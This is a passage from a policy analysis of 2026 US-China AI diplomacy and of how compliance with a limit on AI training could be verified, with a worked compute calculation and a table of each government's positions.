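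The White House described the same two agreements in a fact sheet but called the technology "super intelligence", or SI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to use this term. China's account kept the term "AI". The difference hardly matters for a hotline, but a treaty would need a shared definition of what it restricts.

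The incident channel resembles the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. It could stop one government from mistaking a runaway AI agent for a deliberate attack. But Berkowitz notes that it is unclear which incidents would count and what each side would have to disclose. Public statements also don't specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

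Bessent gave more detail about the dialogue on 10 November. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for "evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". This is the closest the two governments have come to discussing verification with each other. Experts who share testing methods may later agree on what counts as a dangerous result. But each government would still test its own country's models and could keep the results to itself.

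The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi urged the two countries to address its security risks and keep it under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres.

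Bessent said the next day that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes. He also described the agreement more narrowly, as a ban on autonomous AI in "major military actions". A drone that chose its own target in a small strike would break the broad version but perhaps not the narrow one. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how the agreement will work.

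The two governments have therefore accepted talks, warnings and promises about human control, all of which let each government decide what to reveal to the other.

### What verification would require

An inspector checking a limit on AI training has to find out where the chips are and what their owners are doing with them. Finding the chips is easier. Large data centres show up in satellite images and use a lot of electricity. A few companies make the best chips, so inspectors could compare sales records with what they counted on site. Smaller clusters, smuggled chips and chips that China made for itself would be harder to find.

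It is much harder to tell from outside a building what the chips are doing. The same chips can train a new model or answer users' questions with an existing one. Inspectors could look at a developer's records, but the developer might have falsified them or left something out. Researchers have proposed a stronger check in which the developer saves copies of a model during training. The inspector picks two consecutive copies at random and repeats the training between them to see whether the first turns into the second. This can confirm that a declared training run is genuine, but it can't reveal an undeclared one.

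*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) reviews the wider set of options and concludes that checking many kinds of agreement is probably feasible, even if governments need it very soon. This would require substantial political will and some participation from the countries under inspection. The paper also lists technologies whose development must start early, including devices that enforce rules on the chips themselves, data centres that both sides trust, and chips that can run models but not train them. Until these are ready, inspectors would have to rely more on visits and company records.

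*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty that shows how strict an agreement could be. One option in it is to limit how fast chips can exchange data. This would hinder training more than ordinary use, because large training runs need thousands of chips to exchange data constantly, while a model can answer users' questions using fewer chips. If inspectors still could not verify what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off, and inspectors would keep checking that they stayed off.

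The connection limit may be less effective than it sounds. Developers now do much of their training by having a model attempt millions of tasks and rewarding its successes. During those attempts, the chips do almost the same work as chips that serve customers.

Inspections would also expose secrets. A chip count reveals how much computing power a country has and perhaps where it bought the chips. Training records can reveal a company's methods and data, and an inspector who repeats part of a training run needs access to the model itself, at least inside a secure facility. Some data centres also handle private conversations or military work. A data centre that both sides trust could run the check and release only the result, but the technology for this still needs development.

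### A worked example: a limit on training

Suppose the United States and China promised not to train any model with more than 10^26 computing operations, the figure that triggered reporting under Biden's 2023 executive order. An H200 chip can perform about 10^15 operations per second at a precision common in training, and developers might achieve 40% of that in practice. One chip would then do about 3.5 × 10^19 operations a day, so a training run at the limit would take about 2.9 million chip-days.

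A company with 100,000 of these chips could reach the limit in 29 days. Its data centre would use roughly 140 megawatts, about as much as 100,000 American homes, and would be hard to hide. With 10,000 chips, reaching the limit would take more than nine months, but the data centre would need only about 14 megawatts and could pass for an ordinary one. Inspectors would therefore have to look for sites much smaller than the famous ones and add up the computing done at several of them.

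The table sets out what an inspector would need at each step, and which of the two governments' stated positions stand in the way.

| Step | What an inspector would need | Could it be done now? | Positions in the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree on the limit | A common way to count operations, including later training and work split between sites | Yes, though better methods would let developers do more with the same computing power | Trump does not want to "rein in" AI. China defends every country's equal right to develop it |
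| Declare chips and sites | A list of large data centres and their owners, including chips rented abroad | Yes, if both states cooperate | Washington won't cede authority over AI to international bodies. Beijing opposes the export controls that a list could help to enforce |
| Look for undeclared sites | Satellite images, electricity and sales records, and visits at short notice | Partly, because small sites are hard to find | Washington rejects global oversight. Beijing stresses sovereignty but has not publicly ruled out visits |
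| Check what the chips did | Training records, saved copies of models and a secure place to repeat some of the work | Only with the developer's help | Washington wants to protect its lead over China. Beijing wants public oversight of companies but has not offered foreigners access |
| Respond to a violation | A body that can judge the evidence and impose a penalty | Yes, because the obstacle is political | Washington rejects global control. Beijing opposes unilateral penalties but has said less about collective ones |

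American positions rule out every step if an international agency does the checking. China's stated positions rule out less, but because the United States refuses inspections, China has not had to decide whether to accept them. If a future American president accepted inspections on equal terms, China would have to say whether its support for a UN institution included letting inspectors into Chinese laboratories.

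The United States and China could avoid the American objection to global bodies by inspecting each other. But each would then be showing its most valuable secrets to experts from the country it most wants to keep them from. Inspectors from other countries might be easier to accept, provided both sides trusted them not to leak. Even if the United States and China agreed on the rules by themselves, middle powers could train those inspectors and help build the secure facilities.

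The US government also has reasons to develop these methods without endorsing an agency. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out that many would also work for domestic regulation, and suggests that effective verification could encourage governments to reach agreements. Better methods would weaken the argument that China could cheat undetected, though they would not overcome Trump's objection to global governance.

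### What would settle the dispute

A trial inspection would show whether verification works. A country such as Canada could invite foreign inspectors into a data centre, have the developer try to hide a training run, and see whether the inspectors found it and what secrets they learned. If they missed the run, or could find it only by copying the model, a limit on training would be hard to defend no matter which countries joined.

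The EU and its partners could also test whether countries other than the United States and China have enough leverage, by requiring inspections of any developer that sells frontier models to them. If a leading American company agreed over its government's objections, it would be hard to argue that nothing can be done without the United States. The sceptics' case would be strong if the company instead withdrew its products and the coalition dropped the requirement.

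The best evidence about a bilateral deal will come from how the two governments use their incident channel. If the United States promptly warned China that an AI agent had attacked a Chinese company, and gave enough detail for Chinese experts to confirm the account, that would show that the two governments can share embarrassing information. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Disputes over AI chips and export controls were still unresolved after Shenzhen (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). An agreement to let each country's experts run the same tests on one of the other's models would be a small step towards verification, but a bigger one than any the two governments have agreed so far.
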